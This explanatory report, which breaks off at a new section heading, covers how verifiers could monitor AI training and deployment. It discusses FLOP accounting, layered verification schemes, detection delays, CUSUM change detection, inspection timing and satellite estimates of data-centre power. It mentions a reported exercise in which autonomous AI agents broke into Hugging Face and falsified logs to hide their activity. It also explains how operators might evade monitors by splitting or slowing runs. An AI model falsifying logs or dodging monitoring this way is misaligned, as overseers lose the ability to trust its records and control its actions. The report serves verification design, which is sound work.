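# Monitoring AI Training and Deployment with Sparse, Late and Degraded Information

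## What has to be monitored, and why is the view so poor?

Monitoring AI training and deployment means finding out, from outside, whether an AI developer or a data centre is training a large model, how big the run is, and what happens to the finished model. The party that wants to know (the verifier) might be a regulator checking companies in its own country, or a government checking a rival under a treaty. Much of the difficulty arises because the party being monitored (the operator) controls the chips and the software on them, and so controls most of the evidence.

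### Chips, training and the size of a run

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that creates or changes the weights. Chips run the model on data, calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error (the gradient), apply the changes and repeat. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the largest training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to make thousands or millions of these updates. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, and deployment is putting the model to use, for customers or inside the company that built it. Training and inference both happen in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of AI chips with power, cooling and fast networking. An operator can often switch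 the same chips between the two.

Training and inference differ in the traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients over very fast links, while chips that answer a user's question send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would use this difference by giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still serve a model but would be nearly useless in a large training run.

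Researchers count the size of a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run really achieves; it falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

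10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3×10^25 FLOP

A verifier may be able to get the number of chips from purchase records or a walk through the building, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine because it depends on the operator's software. Suppose a rule limits runs to 2×10^25 FLOP. The run above would be legal at 25% utilisation, with a total of 1.9×10^25 FLOP, but would exceed the limit by more than half at 40%. A verifier who knew the number of chips, their peak speed and the dates exactly still could not tell whether the run was legal.

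The total also doesn't depend on where the chips are. Two sites with 5,000 chips each can reach the same figure if they train efficiently together, and Scher and Thiergart expect an operator evading a ban to spread its run this way. A verifier facing a determined state might therefore also have to monitor fairly small data centres.

### Four claims to check

A FLOP count measures the size of a training run but not its purpose. Shavit concedes that training a model for social benefit looks the same from outside as training one for crime, because the hardware is the same and at most the code and data differ. So it matters which claim the verifier wants checked. Verification usually starts with a declaration, the operator's statement of what work its chips are doing, and the worry is hidden training, which is training that the declaration leaves out.

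One claim to verify is that a country has no undeclared sites. Clean inspections of known sites cannot establish this, however many there are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because covert data centres may be hard to find and advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain.

Another claim is that no run at the known sites exceeds a threshold. The verifier can check this by accounting for chip-hours. The 10,000 chips in the example supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and at 40% utilisation a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 6.9 million of them. The verifier must therefore explain more than two-thirds of the hours before it can rule out such a run. If it explained only half, the remaining hours would still be enough for one.

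To check whether the operator conducted a declared run as stated, the verifier needs the record of the run, or some way of testing the record without reading it. The rule might concern the training data, such as whether the text includes code for cyberattacks, or the method, such as what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

The last claim, that an operator uses a deployed model as stated, may be the hardest to check, because it covers every copy of the model. Shavit points out that anyone holding the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside the data centre and monitoring it closely, but this monitoring would not cover a copy that got out.

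*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into checks on declared and undeclared computing. The verifier checks that what the operator declares is true and within the rules, and then that nothing is missing, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Each check is weak alone, because even a flawless audit of one run is worth little if there is an undeclared cluster elsewhere, and a complete register of chips does not show what they compute.

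### Sparse, late and degraded

Observation is sparse when the verifier sees only a few places or a few moments. The verifier may miss older chips, for instance. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that monitoring would need, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. A training run small enough to fit on those untracked chips could go undetected. If 2,000 chips of the kind in the example were untracked, their owner could train a model with about 6×10^24 FLOP in 90 days without appearing in any record.

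Information is late when the verifier learns of a violation only after it is well under way or over. The detection delay is the time from the start of the violation until the verifier learns of it. Shavit's inspectors would examine chips for evidence of a forbidden run in the past few months, so a 90-day run could finish and its owner could copy the weights before anyone looked. States may want some delay. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats the lag between an activity and its verification as something for states to negotiate, because older information reveals less. The tolerable delay depends on what the verifier could still do with the finding.

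Degraded data are incomplete, blurred or false. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, relaying Reuters, describes a recent safety exercise in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. A verifier who relies on logs therefore has to consider whether the AI system may have falsified them, as well as whether the company providing them is honest.

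Cost explains some of this. Somebody has to pay for making and installing sensors, for inspectors and, as Baker and colleagues note, perhaps for replacing chips that are too insecure to trust. Secrecy is also an obstacle, and more money would not remove it. A developer's weights, data and code are its trade secrets, and a full record of a training run contains all of them. Harack and colleagues also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will run sensitive work on the same kinds of chips, so the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure.

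Shavit models an operator with something to hide as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator accepts inspection and offers whatever evidence looks best, so a record with no sign of violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be if the operator didn't know it was being monitored. A refusal is also ambiguous, because an honest company protecting its designs and a dishonest one hiding a forbidden training run may refuse in the same words. Baker and colleagues mention a remedy from nuclear non-proliferation, which is to write the duty to cooperate into the agreement so that refusal is itself a violation.

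### Levels of access

How much a verifier can establish depends on how far the operator lets it in.

| Access | What the verifier obtains | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite images, evidence of chip purchases and power supply, intelligence | What the chips compute |
| Site visits | A count of the chips; cameras to show whether any leave | The computations, even during the visit |
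| Off-chip sensors | Power draw or network traffic, from devices the verifier owns | Code and data, unless the devices capture and decode them |
| Logs | The operator's record of its jobs, data and saved weights | Whatever the operator left out or altered |
| The chip itself | Readings and memory snapshots that the chip produces | Whatever a compromised chip or its software conceals |

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools, though a visit does confirm where the hardware is. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors who count chips and install cameras don't need tamper-proof chips that report their own location. Such inspections are politically difficult, but they are possible now.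 The chips would need much better protection, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false location.

Sources further down the table give more detail but are not always more trustworthy. On-chip telemetry, the readings a chip produces about itself, is detailed, but it passes through hardware and software that the operator controls. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, and that chips with new monitoring features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock. They are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which manufacturers can make with older, easier methods, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

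Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the same devices. They say the strongest network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, would need redesigned hardware around the chip, and they expect states to be able to evade both on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances substantially. The two estimates are compatible if a few months is enough to produce a working device, but producing one that a hostile state cannot fool requires the further research. A treaty between rivals would need the second kind of device, so the longer estimate applies.

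### From one scheme to six layers

Shavit's paper was the first to work out the idea in technical detail. It took nuclear inspection as its model. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states to tell which they are doing. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector later takes a random sample of chips and checks that retraining from the transcript would lead to the weights in the snapshots, using a method that keeps the contents confidential. A snapshot without a matching transcript points to hidden training. Governments also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock. Shavit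 presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems and limited it to large runs on specialised chips.

In the same year, Mauricio Baker drew lessons for such monitoring from the history of nuclear arms control. In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues surveyed verification methods and sorted them by the access they require. Late that year, Scher and Thiergart started from three things governments might want to verify: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic. They assumed that the likely cheats were well-resourced states, and concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them.

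By 2025 the single scheme had become a stack. Baker and colleagues, in a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review, describe six layers:

- security features built into the chips, which log what the chips do
- network taps
- analog sensors such as power meters, combined with checks that declared work is reproducible and adds up to the total the meters suggest
- whistleblower programmes
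- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that the six are largely independent.

That independence matters a great deal. Suppose three layers each detect 70% of real violations. If they fail independently, all three miss a violation only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they fail for a common reason, the figure could stay near 30%. The paper's own table includes layers that could fail for common reasons. Both off-chip layers are likely to need a secure computing cluster, trusted by both sides, to analyse their data. Whistleblowing and interviews are both less effective if only a few loyal people know about a violation. Adding layers also increases false alarms. If three methods each wrongly flag an honest operator in 5% of years, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag it in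 about 14% of years.

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues assess which agreements such tools could support. They judge that states could already verify a project that pools AI resources. They think rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, and they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then. Their main design relies on cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie an operator to a piece of data without revealing it. Chips or network devices issue the commitments during the computation. The operator later submits the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured. Software there checks whether the data match the commitments and obey the rules, and only the verdict leaves the data centre.

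Harack and colleagues also assume that operators will be able to train across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. Shavit's framework relies instead on frontier training staying large and dependent on specialised hardware. If Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumption is right, the verifier needs many more observation points for the same confidence.

The field working on these proposals is small but growing. The LessWrong post *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about an early workshop in Berkeley, described verification as a problem that influential people had noticed but not acted on. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on getting trustworthy evidence from AI systems without full access to them, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

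### The position in December 2026

No government has announced anything close to these designs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the United States and China held a first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September 2026. After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

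The channel would carry what each government chose to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. The details of the channel were still open when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and Trump declared his opposition to any "globalist" regulation of AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no means of checking the promise. This is also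 the area where Harack and colleagues think verification has least to offer.

In the meantime, Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened these restrictions in the week of the summit, including those on chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Shavit had suggested, as had Baker and colleagues, that reliable checks on how chips are used might one day make such blanket controls unnecessary.

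In the United States, monitoring depends on the companies' cooperation. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government seeks a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Access to a finished model doesn't let the government see the training run or other models that the developer keeps for its own use.

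On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, they agreed to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to track repairs. These commitments are not legally enforceable and do not give the government its own measurements. The companies hire the auditors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, though her firm sells this kind of assessment and so has a stake in the issue.

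The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for their next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

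## How late can a finding arrive and still be useful?

How late a finding can arrive and still be useful depends on what the operator gains from the violation, when it gains it, and how much of the time before then is taken up by the verifier's own procedures. A verifier that learns of a forbidden training run halfway through can demand that the operator stop, but one that learns of it a month after the run has finished can only punish the operator or watch for the model in use.

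### Where the days go

To be useful, a finding must leave officials time to respond. Suppose an operator starts hidden training on day 0. The first reading that could show it may come within the hour if the verifier has a meter on site, or after months if the verifier relies on inspectors. For a deployed model, the first reading may be a report from someone the model has harmed. The reading then has to reach the verifier, and someone has to analyse it, often together with later readings. A power-meter test that needs a day of data, for example, takes at least a day to give a result. Officials must then decide whether the result amounts to a violation before they respond, and they take longer to act on an uncertain alarm than on a clear one.

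Say a site takes a reading every week and sends in its readings every month. The analysis takes ten days, the decision two weeks and the response another week. In the worst case, 68 days pass between the violation and the response (7 + 30 + 10 + 14 + 7). Taking readings hourly would save at most a week, while sending them daily would save about a month without any new sensor.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the same mixture of fast and slow steps at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's database of open sources collects news, trade announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries by hand, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Under an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a state must report formally once a year, though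 some states volunteer reports every month or quarter. The agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year. An item can therefore enter the database within hours but not be used in a review until months later.

### The nuclear deadline

The IAEA bases its deadlines on the time a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb, which the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* calls the conversion time. The estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything it needs except the nuclear components, and it excludes transport and final assembly. The glossary's 2001 edition set "timeliness detection goals" to match the conversion time. These goals determine how often inspectors must check that nobody has removed enough material for a weapon.

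| Material | Conversion time (2022 edition) | Detection goal (2001 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Longer timeliness goals could apply in states that the agency had concluded were declaring everything. The 2022 edition still links inspection frequency to timeliness goals, but the agency now also sets targets for individual states, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period. IAEA (2014) presented these targets as a way to focus on objectives rather than carry out a fixed list of activities everywhere.

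The goals don't guarantee that a diversion is found before the bomb parts are finished. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the next monthly check. That estimate assumes everything else is ready. Few states would be so well prepared, so most would take longer and the gap would be shorter.

The deadline also depends on how much material is assumed to be enough for a weapon. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a threshold of 8 kg. A paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, repeats an earlier proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If 1 kg of plutonium is enough for a weapon, a system designed to detect the loss of 8 kg may detect it too late, however often inspectors visit. An AI rule with a FLOP threshold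 has the same weakness if a model trained with far less compute can be dangerous.

Even an established inspectorate has struggled to meet the timeliness goals. Heinonen (2017), in a paper for the Washington think tank FDD, reports that in 2000 the agency had 276 facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material to check. It fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of them and partly met them at 7%, which leaves about 22 facilities where it failed. A facility earned a partial pass if inspectors had carried out the required checks in more than 70% of the intervals and had not overrun certain other time limits by more than 30%. Because these scores measure only whether checks were done on time, they can't show how quickly the agency would have caught a real diversion.

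The historical record is better than those figures might suggest, partly because nuclear programmes are slow. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early version of the system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. In each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, though Iraq came close. There was time for intelligence or a change of policy to make up for the weak verification. A three-month training run leaves much less time for that.

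### Choosing a deadline for a training run

There is no agreed AI equivalent of conversion time. One candidate is the end of the training run, which is easy to define. But developers save intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a run, and a checkpoint from day 60 of a 90-day run has already had two-thirds of the training. An earlier and more worrying candidate is therefore the moment when somebody can copy a usable checkpoint. Shavit points out that copying is undetectable, so if a finding arrives after that moment, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. The moment is also hard to date, because a model's abilities improve during training without any clear point at which it becomes dangerous.

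The last deadline is the model's first use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement. That delay would give the verifier some extra time if the danger were public release, but not if the developer starts using the model internally on the day training ends.

The deadline for a finding depends on the rule being enforced. A regulator that only wants to test models before release can use the release date, because courts can still hold the company and its staff to account afterwards. Between rival states, the right deadline seems to be when training produces the first dangerous checkpoint, because the state that trained the model may keep the advantage whatever the others do.

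The rule also determines when the violation starts. The run in the example above uses 10,000 chips to perform about 3×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and it crosses a limit of 2×10^25 FLOP on about day 58. An inspector who arrives on day 30 and sees everything still finds no breach of the limit. If the rule also requires operators to declare large runs before they start, the same run, if undeclared, is in violation from day 0, and the verifier gains about 58 days in which a finding can stop it.

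A finding that misses every deadline can still have some value as a deterrent if the operator expects a penalty that outweighs the gain. How well this works is disputable, since the IAEA attributes deterrence to the risk of *early* detection. Baker argues that states must be able to catch violators quickly as well as reliably, partly because weak verification gives a state that would prefer to comply more reason to cheat first, for fear that others will.

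### How long runs last

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimated training times for 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

The growth should stop at some point, because a developer that waits can buy better chips. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post, sets out the simplest form of the argument. A developer has a fixed budget and a fixed date by which the model must be ready, D years away. If computing per dollar improves at a rate g, buying chips after s years gives e^(gs) times as much computing power but leaves only D − s years to use it:

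total computation ∝ e^(gs) × (D − s)

This is largest when D − s = 1/g, so no run should last longer than 1/g. If only hardware improves, at g = 0.281 per year, the limit is 42.6 months. Better algorithms shorten it, because a run that starts later can use those too. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later estimated that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, which gives g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4 and a limit of 8.6 months.

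On its trend, frontier runs would reach that limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length grows 1.4 times a year until then, a frontier run in December 2026 would last about seven and a half months. This estimate is extrapolated from a fitted line, and individual runs may differ from it a great deal.

Seven months would be a comfortable margin for monthly inspections, but the trend describes the largest runs, which grow every year. A rule usually sets a fixed size, and the time needed for a run of that size is falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If an operator's own stock of chips grew at that rate, and it could use them all as efficiently, a run that takes 90 days now would take 36 days next year and 14 the year after.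 Frontier runs could therefore lengthen while a verifier's chance of interrupting a run just over the legal limit shrinks. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for thousands of chips running for multiple months, so a 14-day run would fall outside that description even if it exceeded the FLOP limit.

Fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts a finished model, shortens the margin further because it usually takes a small fraction of the original computation. If it takes 1%, the 10,000 chips in the example would finish in less than a day, and 1,000 of them would finish in nine days. Shavit, whose scheme covers only large runs, acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can do substantial harm. A verifier may therefore correctly confirm that the original run was legal and still have only a few days to notice that someone is fine-tuning the model for a forbidden purpose.

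### What a reporting lag costs

Suppose a hidden run lasts 90 days, with inspections on days 30, 60 and 90. Each inspection has a 50% chance of finding the violation, which is also the "medium" level at which the IAEA plans some of its sampling. If the chances are independent and results are available at once, the chance that all three inspections miss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the verifier has an 87.5% chance of learning of the run by day 90.

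If the same inspections have a lag of 30 days, the results arrive on days 60, 90 and 120. The third comes too late, and the chance falls to 75%. If the lag is 45 days, only the first result arrives in time, on day 75, and the chance is 50%.

The choice of deadline changes the result about as much as the lag does:

| Lag | Usable checkpoint copied on day 60 | Run ends on day 90 | First use on day 120 |
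|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 30 days | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 45 days | 0% | 50% | 75% |

If the operator used twice as many chips and finished in 45 days, only the first inspection would fall within the run. The chance of learning in time would be 50% with no lag and zero with a 30-day lag. More frequent inspections would help if the results also arrived faster.

Repeated inspections, like layers of monitoring, can also all fail for the same reason. If the same false log would fool the inspectors every time, three visits are no more useful than one, and changing the method on each visit may help more than visiting more often.

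### Adding up weak readings

Unlike occasional inspections, a meter can produce readings continuously, but each reading may be nearly useless by itself. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with "protracted diversion", in which a state removes material in small amounts that take months to add up to enough for a weapon. The IAEA distinguishes this from "abrupt diversion", in which the state takes the material all at once. An operator could likewise run hidden training on a small share of its chips, so that no single reading looks unusual.

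Testing every reading separately works badly. The 2022 glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm probability for a statistical test. At that rate, an annual check produces about one false alarm a century, but hourly readings produce one about every four days. A stricter test would reduce the false alarms but also miss a small, steady change.

E. S. Page proposed a better procedure in 1954, for quality control in factories. It is known as CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and it works like this:

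1. For each reading x, calculate how probable it would be if the operator were cheating, p₁(x), and if it were complying, p₀(x).
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio, ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]. This is positive if the reading fits cheating better, and negative if it fits compliance better.
3. Add it to a running score. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

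The reset in the third step matters because the verifier doesn't know when cheating might start. Without it, a year of honest readings would build up a large negative score, and a new violation would have to cancel that out before it could raise the alarm.

Suppose readings from an honest site have a standard deviation of 10 units, and hidden training would raise their average by 4.5. If the readings are normally distributed, each one adds 0.045 × (deviation from the honest average − 2.25) to the score. A reading 12 units above the honest average raises the score from zero to 0.44. A reading 5 below then lowers it to 0.11, and one 8 above raises it to 0.37. A reading 15 below would take the score to −0.41, so it resets to zero.

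While the operator is cheating, the score in this example rises by an average of 0.1 per reading. This average is the information per reading, measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A nat is a fairly large amount: 0.1 nats multiplies the odds of cheating by only about 1.1. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the verifier will accept. Setting h = ln(average time between false alarms) is enough to keep them to the chosen rate, and dividing the threshold by the average rise gives the delay:

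delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, the threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.2. At 0.1 nats per reading, the score takes about 92 readings to reach it. That is about four days of hourly readings, or three months of daily readings, by which time the 90-day run is over. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no other procedure can be much faster in the worst case.

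The comparison between hourly and daily readings isn't quite fair, because one false alarm per 10,000 readings means one every 14 months with hourly readings and one every 27 years with daily ones. If the verifier accepts one false alarm every 14 months in both cases, the threshold for daily readings falls to ln 417 = 6.0 and the delay falls to about 60 days, which is still 15 times as long as the delay with hourly readings.

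The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay. A verifier that takes hourly readings at 100 sites and averages one false alarm per 10,000 readings would get one about every four days. To get only one every 14 months across all the sites, it would have to raise the threshold to ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, which would increase the delay from 92 hours to 138. Poor information has a far larger effect, since halving the information per reading doubles the delay.

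An operator can exploit this by running the hidden training more slowly. In the example, the information per reading depends on the square of the shift. If the operator halves the intensity of the training, the run takes twice as long, 180 days instead of 90, but the verifier needs four times as many readings, about 368. Collecting them takes about 15 days with hourly readings but a year with daily readings, and by then the run is long finished.

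The formula is optimistic. It treats each reading as independent, but a data centre's power draw at ten o'clock is usually close to its draw at nine, so the second reading adds less information than the first, and taking sixty readings an hour instead of one won't give sixty times the information. It also assumes the verifier knows what honest readings look like. If the operator introduces new software that legitimately changes the average, the score climbs just as it would during a violation. Finally, the formula leaves out the time it takes for readings to reach the verifier. A site that collects hourly readings but sends them in once a month can add up to 30 days to a four-day delay.

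### When to inspect

When the verifier depends on visits, a regular schedule lets the operator plan around them. If inspectors come every 30 days, the operator can start a 20-day job as they leave and finish it before they return, so none of the year's 12 visits would happen during the job.

Mathematicians have studied this as a game in which the operator chooses when to start cheating and the inspector chooses when to look. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), Harvey Diamond looks for the inspection schedule that minimizes the expected delay before detection when the operator chooses the best time to start. Suppose a 90-day period ends with a fixed inspection, the inspector can add one more at any time, and every inspection detects any cheating under way. If the operator knows that the extra inspection will be on day 45, it can get 45 days of undetected work by starting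 on day 0 or just after that inspection.

Choosing the day at random can reduce this delay, but not if every day is equally likely, because an operator that starts on day 0 would still have an average of 45 days before the visit. The best schedule picks only from the first 57 days, with later days steadily more likely. The expected delay is then 90/e, or about 33 days, if the operator starts on any of those 57 days, and less if it starts later. This cuts the worst-case expected delay by about 12 days without adding a visit.

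That gain depends on secrecy. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty analysed sequential versions of the game, in which the operator can react to past inspections. Suppose the operator sees the extra inspection and knows that there won't be another before day 90. It can toss a coin on day 0 to decide whether to start a violation at once or wait until the inspectors have gone. If they come on day x, the violation runs for x days before detection in the first case and 90 − x in the second. The average is 45 days for every x, so random timing no longer helps.

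The verifier can avoid this by making the number of visits unpredictable as well as the dates. It could give every day a 1 in 30 chance of an inspection, regardless of when the last one was. The inspectors would still come about 12 times a year, but an operator that starts a 20-day job just after a visit would face a 49% chance of another before it finishes. But about 5% of 90-day periods would have no inspection, so a verifier would probably want to set a maximum interval too.

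The IAEA already uses some of these ideas. Its agreements allow it to make some routine inspections without notice, and at fuel fabrication plants it combines short notice with random dates. Operators of these plants file their operating data in a "mailbox" in near real time, so inspectors can compare what they find with a declaration made before the operator knew they were coming. The same arrangement would suit a data centre, where the operator could file a daily list of jobs.

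AI inspections would need much shorter notice periods than nuclear ones. Routine nuclear inspections normally require at least 24 hours' notice for plutonium and for uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week for everything else. Moving or replacing nuclear material takes time, and the attempt may leave traces. An AI operator can stop a prohibited training job and load a permitted one within a day, so even 24 hours' notice could be enough to hide a violation unless the chips or the verifier's own devices keep a record.

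A lasting record makes detection depend less on when the visit happens. The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event from how often it checks and how long evidence of the event lasts. If evidence of the 20-day job lasts for another 30 days, even the predictable monthly visit will come in time to find it. But by then the operator will have had about ten days since the job finished to copy the weights.

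## What can be seen without access to the data centre?

Inspections need the operator's consent. A verifier without it has to rely on satellite images, public records, data on chip sales, intercepted messages and people willing to talk. These sources vary widely in how current they are and in what they miss.

| Source | What it measures | How often it is refreshed | Age when read | What it cannot distinguish |
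|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators | Every few days for free, coarse images; on order for sharp ones | Days for an image, months for a published estimate | Training from inference |
| Thermal images | Heat leaving the site | Whenever a satellite or drone passes | Days | AI from other heavy computing |
| Permits | Planned generators and buildings | Once per application or amendment | Months or years | Plans from what exists |
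| Grid records | Electricity supplied | Monthly or faster, if the utility shares them | Weeks | AI from other steady loads |
| Chip sales and customs data | Number of chips, first buyer | Per shipment or per quarter | Months | The buyer from the real user |
| Timed replies from chips | Greatest possible distance from a known server | On request | Almost none | Who is using the chip |
| Intercepted communications | Messages and signals | Irregularly | Not public | Depends on the message |
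| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know | Irregularly | Days to years | Truth from error or invention |

### Estimating a data centre's power from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the power of large AI data centres from open sources. They learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media posts or existing databases, then look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over most places about every five days, are detailed enough to show land being cleared and roofs going up. Counting the fans requires commercial images at about 30 cm per pixel or better.

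Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Watching a known site is therefore cheap, but searching a country the size of Spain for an unknown one would cost at least $7.5 million for a single pass.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the building has to get rid of it. Their number and size give the capacity of each cooling unit, and from there:

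IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at one building of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

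The model is usually less accurate than that. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Where another figure was available for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But the researchers had already adjusted the model using some of those comparisons, so this isn't an independent test. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. The researchers first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had used their cooling-tower model on air-cooled condensers.

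Permits help to catch such errors. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators. The application lists their number and capacity, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. But these documents describe plans, which can change. Backup capacity can also be well below the site's peak power, and many places publish no permits at all. Even for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the most publicised in the world, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

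### How quickly the estimate goes out of date

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* record, last updated on 3 September 2026, gives the whole site 237 MW of IT power. By early December, that figure was three months old, about as long as the 90-day run in the earlier example. The delay hardly matters for tracking the building itself, because construction takes months or years.

The computing power inside can change much faster. The same record lists Omaha at 199,000 H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It projects 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, with 395 MW of electrical power. Electrical power would grow by two-thirds while computing power would multiply by about 4.5, because newer chips do more work per watt. Satellite images would show the new cooling equipment but not the new chips. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what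 the owner had bought by the previous quarter.

### Why capacity doesn't show use

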